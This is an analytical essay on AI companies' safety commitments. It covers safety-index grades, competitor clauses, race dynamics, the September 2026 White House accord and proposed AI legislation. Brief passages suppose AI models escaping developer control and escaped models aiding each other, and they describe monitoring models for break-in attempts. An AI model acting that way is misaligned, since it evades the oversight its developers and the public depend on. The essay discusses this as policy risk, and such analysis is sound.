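The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table compares these grades with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, and in the December 2025 edition. The numbers run from 0 to 4.3.

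| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

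The companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for this in the December edition. In July 2026, no company got more than a D+.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. The published policies support this conclusion for Anthropic and Google, and only partly for OpenAI, which added a clause about competitors in 2025 but kept its duty to halt work on the most dangerous models. The evidence predates OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August and Anthropic's delay of its next model in November.

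In arguing against pausing alone, Anthropic described what Williams and Freund call a collective action problem. The Seoul signatories' joint promise should have solved that problem, but it didn't because companies set their own thresholds, most never wrote a clear duty to halt into their policies, and nobody could enforce the text. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive again expressed support for a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

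There are good reasons to question the grades. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, and Axios pointed out that several reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the institute's website. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, and on another for answering its survey.

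All three companies with failing grades had ignored the survey, as had Alibaba. They may have lost marks because the reviewers could not see some of their safety work, or companies that neglect safety may also be less inclined to answer questions about it. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers decide which safeguards to add. That may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the policy it promised in Seoul.

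eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The order of the leading companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, although the researchers used different methods and had different views. Further down the order is less stable. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because its policy made more explicit commitments, while the institute's reviewers put it well behind.

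The grades are a poor measure of erosion. Six of the seven companies in both July editions scored higher in 2026. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 over a year in which it withdrew its best-known promise, the pause commitment, because the score is an average and new reports and tests can make up for that loss. The editions are also hard to compare. OpenAI improved on July 2025 but fell from a C+ to a C after December, when the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

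### Do larger companies keep more of their promises?

The White House scores cover 16 companies of very different sizes, which allows a simple comparison by size. The table groups the companies by their approximate stock market value at the end of 2024, or by their last reported valuation if they were private. Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 37%, but their averages are consistent only with a score of 50%, so the table uses 50%.

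| Value at the end of 2024 | Companies, most valuable first, with their scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion | Apple 13%, Nvidia 50%, Microsoft 73%, Google 77%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 58% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | Salesforce 50%, IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Palantir 37%, OpenAI 83% | 55% |
| Under $20 billion | Anthropic 80%, Scale AI 37%, Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 47% |

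More valuable companies did somewhat better on average, contrary to what we would expect if size alone weakened commitments. But this pattern is sensitive to individual companies. Without Apple, the top group's average rises to 67%, and without Anthropic, the bottom group's falls to 38%. The rank correlation is 0.24 for all 16 companies and 0.51 without Apple, where 1 means that two orderings match exactly and about 0 means that they are unrelated.

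Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and it owed its value to phones rather than AI models. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot, and its valuation of about $157 billion greatly understated its power in the AI market. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. The forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, so its members may score well because they know what to publish.

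A large company can also hire people to write policies, answer surveys and document tests, which may explain some of its advantage even if its products are no safer. That advantage nearly disappears in the assessment of safety policies, where Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia scored between 16% and 20%, close to the median. All four scored below G42 and far below Anthropic.

OpenAI ranked first, but a company can score high while its commitments erode. The study's evidence runs to the end of 2024, and that year OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Breaking that promise did not lower its score because the promise was not in the White House text, though OpenAI did miss the point for empowering trust and safety teams. The study also scored companies only once, so a company that was abandoning its commitments could get the same score as one that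 was catching up. Testing whether growth weakens promises would require scoring the same promises at the same companies several times, and counting separately those that are expensive to keep.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign.

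Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

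These are among the things the companies' own policies lack most. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia at zero for internal audit, and Google, Meta and xAI at only 10% for outside audit. OpenAI already had a board committee that could review safety decisions, so the accord requires less change from OpenAI there than from Google, whose policy named no such body.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets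 deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

The promise to hire an auditor is specific enough to check, and its deadline is much sooner than the one set in Seoul. The promise about the board committee is weaker because a company that misses the date can still say it aimed to meet it. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish or for the companies to publish the findings. The public may know by early January whether all six companies have hired an auditor, but it may never learn whether the auditors were satisfied.

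## Market power or competition: which loosens commitments

xAI weakened its safety policy while it had little of the AI market, and Google let DeepMind's ethics board fade away when no rival threatened its main business. Commitments can therefore erode without market power and without strong competition. Either might still make erosion more likely. The developers' own records cannot separate the two, but economic theory and evidence from other industries help, and so does a look at whether companies want laws that would bind their rivals too.

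### What a secure lead changes

A dominant company can delay a model for two months and still keep most of its customers. It also has the profits to pay for testing and security. Political parties that govern alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalitions, perhaps for a similar reason.

The opposing argument is that market power weakens a developer's incentive to keep its safety commitments. A young developer that promises to be careful may attract researchers who would refuse to work for a less careful employer. It may also gain donors, early customers and some patience from regulators. Once customers depend on its products and it can outbid others for staff, it needs this goodwill less.

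As a company gains market power, its promises may therefore become both easier to keep and less useful to it. The balance between these effects probably varies by promise. A promise to delay a model is hard to keep mainly because rivals keep going, so a secure lead should make it much easier. Managers dislike letting outsiders overrule them whether or not they have rivals, so a lead should do much less to help a company keep a promise to allow this.

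### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the case against competition. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

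Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much the team minds losing. If its enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If they all know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level equals its lead in capability over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

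Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own.

| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |
| Value to the second company of staying behind | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value to the second company of cutting safety just enough to overtake | Almost 0.1 | Almost 0.4 |

With the small lead, the leader cannot raise its safety level above 0.2 without giving the second company a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the second company could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.5 to the second company, and staying behind only 0.3 (a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5). If the leader stays at 0.2, the second company gains nothing by overtaking. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can be completely safe.

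Adding rivals usually raises the risk of disaster because it shrinks the typical capability gap between the top two teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity between teams stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. But extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

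In this model, a secure lead protects safety, but that result depends on assuming that a disaster wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain. A real developer might bear only a small part of the harm its AI system did to other people, and could then cut corners on safety even without a close rival. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas AI developers have sold competing systems for years to customers who can leave, and governments can intervene. The model shows how competition could override a developer's sincere wish to be careful, but not how often that happens.

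The leaders of AI companies reason similarly. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, part of the company's duty to delay depends on whether it has a significant lead. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. He has also argued that global cooperation becomes more essential as AI approaches superhuman ability.

### Car inspections and tariff cuts

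Some of the best evidence that competition can encourage misconduct comes from car emissions testing in New York State. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages can't compete for customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A garage that fails a car risks losing years of repair work, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

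*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the chance that a car passed, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

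Crowded districts might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the researchers also looked at facilities that test only the fleets of organisations such as police forces, universities and utilities. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages, and more effect on those for older cars, which were easier to manipulate. It increased leniency more at garages in their first year than at established ones.

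These comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that competition caused the leniency, at least in a market where customers want the rule broken. AI customers sometimes want that too. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's two limits, and another supplier took Anthropic's place within hours. Many ordinary users would probably also prefer a model that refuses fewer requests and is released sooner. But AI developers can compete on price and quality, so they have less need than New York's garages to compete on leniency.

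Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that competition raised the social responsibility ratings of American manufacturers. She studied 34 large cuts in import tariffs from 1992 onwards, which lowered the average tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% and exposed domestic companies to more foreign competition. She matched 254 companies in the affected industries with 254 similar companies in unaffected ones, and compared how their ratings changed between the three years before a cut and the three years after.

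The ratings count a company's strengths in areas such as employee relations, product quality and the environment. Companies facing more competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 strengths more than the others, an increase of 18% to 23% on their starting average of 1.75. Flammer argues that companies facing more competition could not easily beat foreign rivals on cost, so they tried to stand out through better relations with people in their home country. The effect was stronger in companies that sold to consumers.

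The gains went mostly to customers and employees, and less to the environment and society at large. That limits what we can learn about AI from the study, because precautions against catastrophes mostly protect people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. Flammer also counted only each company's strengths, because she considered it unreliable to combine them with the separate list of concerns. A company could therefore have gained points for a new staff programme while behaving worse elsewhere.

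Other research is just as divided. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, which uses data from 48 countries between 2002 and 2015, finds that stronger competition increased companies' socially responsible activities, especially where social norms favoured them. ECGI's *When market frictions reduce, carbon performance improves* uses American tariff cuts to argue that competition made companies more carbon-efficient. But *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* finds that Chinese companies facing more competition had worse environmental records, and concludes that they mostly could not escape competition by being greener.

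Stricter rules can also lead to cheating. In Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Chopra reports that each 1% tightening of emissions standards raised the probability of misconduct by carmakers by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of competition. Carmakers tended to comply on expensive models whose profit margins covered the cost, which supports the idea that a company able to charge high prices can better afford to keep its promises.

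These studies are consistent if competition improves conduct that customers notice and value, and worsens conduct when customers gain from a breach or can't see it. AI safety commitments cover both kinds of conduct. Business customers want a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, so competition should make developers more careful to prevent those failures. Few customers can tell whether a developer thoroughly tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons, and even those who can must wait for the testing to finish before they get the new model.

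Companies in competitive markets do not always copy their least scrupulous rival. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small companies can resist misconduct if companies respond to new entrants by finding niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits seems to fit this model, since it had a reputation for safety and many people feel strongly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Few customers are likely to feel strongly about a threshold for automated research, though.

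### How competitor clauses work

Competitor clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what already exists.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies compared, or appeared to compare, their models' risks with those of competitors' models. The table shows the policies as they stood in October 2025.

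| Company | What can loosen its requirements | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (replaced in February 2026) | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
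| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | No announcement required |
| Meta | The threat could occur without Meta's model | None, because the model then does not meet the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including models with downloadable weights, already give similar help | None, because this is one factor in the overall risk assessment |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools, possibly including other models, already give similar help | None, because the threshold counts only help beyond that |

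OpenAI's clause applies to a model the company already considers dangerous, so invoking the clause requires a visible decision. Meta makes its comparison with rivals earlier, when it decides whether its model is dangerous enough to meet the threshold. A rival's release could keep Meta's model below that threshold without Meta lowering a safeguard or announcing anything. Such comparisons deserve at least as much scrutiny as OpenAI's clause, though Meta's policy is unclear about how the company makes them.

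Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is usually sensible but object to using competitors as the baseline. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own will not noticeably increase the total risk.

Each of these judgments is hard. In 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

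Even with perfect information, total risk could rise. A would-be bomb-maker might not know which model has the weakest safeguards, might find it hard to switch, or might get further by combining two models. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a careless model. The risk of losing control of AI could grow faster still. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might also help each other.

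Another worry is that safeguards could decline gradually, through steps that each look small. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each accepts 10% more risk than the one before. The fifth model would be about 60% riskier than the model that preceded all five. The decline could be faster if one careless developer led several others to lower their safeguards at once.

These are warnings about what could happen. A clause with strict conditions may still be better than an unconditional promise that a company later abandons. But the same reasoning would seem odd in an older industry such as aviation. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

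### Do companies want rules that bind everyone?

If competition prevents companies from keeping their promises, they should welcome laws that hold their rivals to the same standard. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill. But a company that blames its rivals for its own weaker safeguards is harder to believe if it also resists rules that would apply to all of them.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in March 2026 that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

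The record partly supports him. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required the largest developers to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill and then gave it cautious support, but the governor vetoed it. The next year Anthropic endorsed a narrower California law that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. So the charge is fairer to some companies than to others. American laws also might not have slowed the race much, since they would have done little to restrain developers in China.

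OpenAI now asks for common rules. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could be loosened as safety methods and people's own capabilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model.

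Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". It is not yet a commitment in the sense used here, because nobody could check it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence would satisfy the monitoring test. It is also not settled who would review the evidence or who could order a pause.

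OpenAI also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and suggested using it with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Developers need a common measure to set a shared limit, but if they publish better measures of their progress before agreeing on a binding limit, they might intensify the race. In the race model, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a company that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners.

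Anthropic's proposal was more specific and drew a much worse reaction. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

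Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's version is much weaker. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

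The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. New York's garages are good reason to take that prediction seriously, because they too were private businesses that enforced a public rule on customers who could go elsewhere, and the state at least licensed and audited them.

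*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise that part so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that courts should guard against abuse of the government's power to block models, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it.

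Mowshowitz thinks this misses the main problem. He argues that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also points out that officials have already stopped one of Anthropic's models this way, though he thinks they handled it terribly.

The government's treatment of Anthropic is a more likely explanation than competition for the draft's weak power to block models. Competition does not explain it very well because a stronger power would have applied to Anthropic's American rivals too, and the company says it wants rules for everyone. After the federal ban in February and the forced withdrawal of its two best models in June, the company had good reason to want a judge involved. But the limits it proposed would protect every developer from any future government, even one with sound evidence that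 a model was dangerous.
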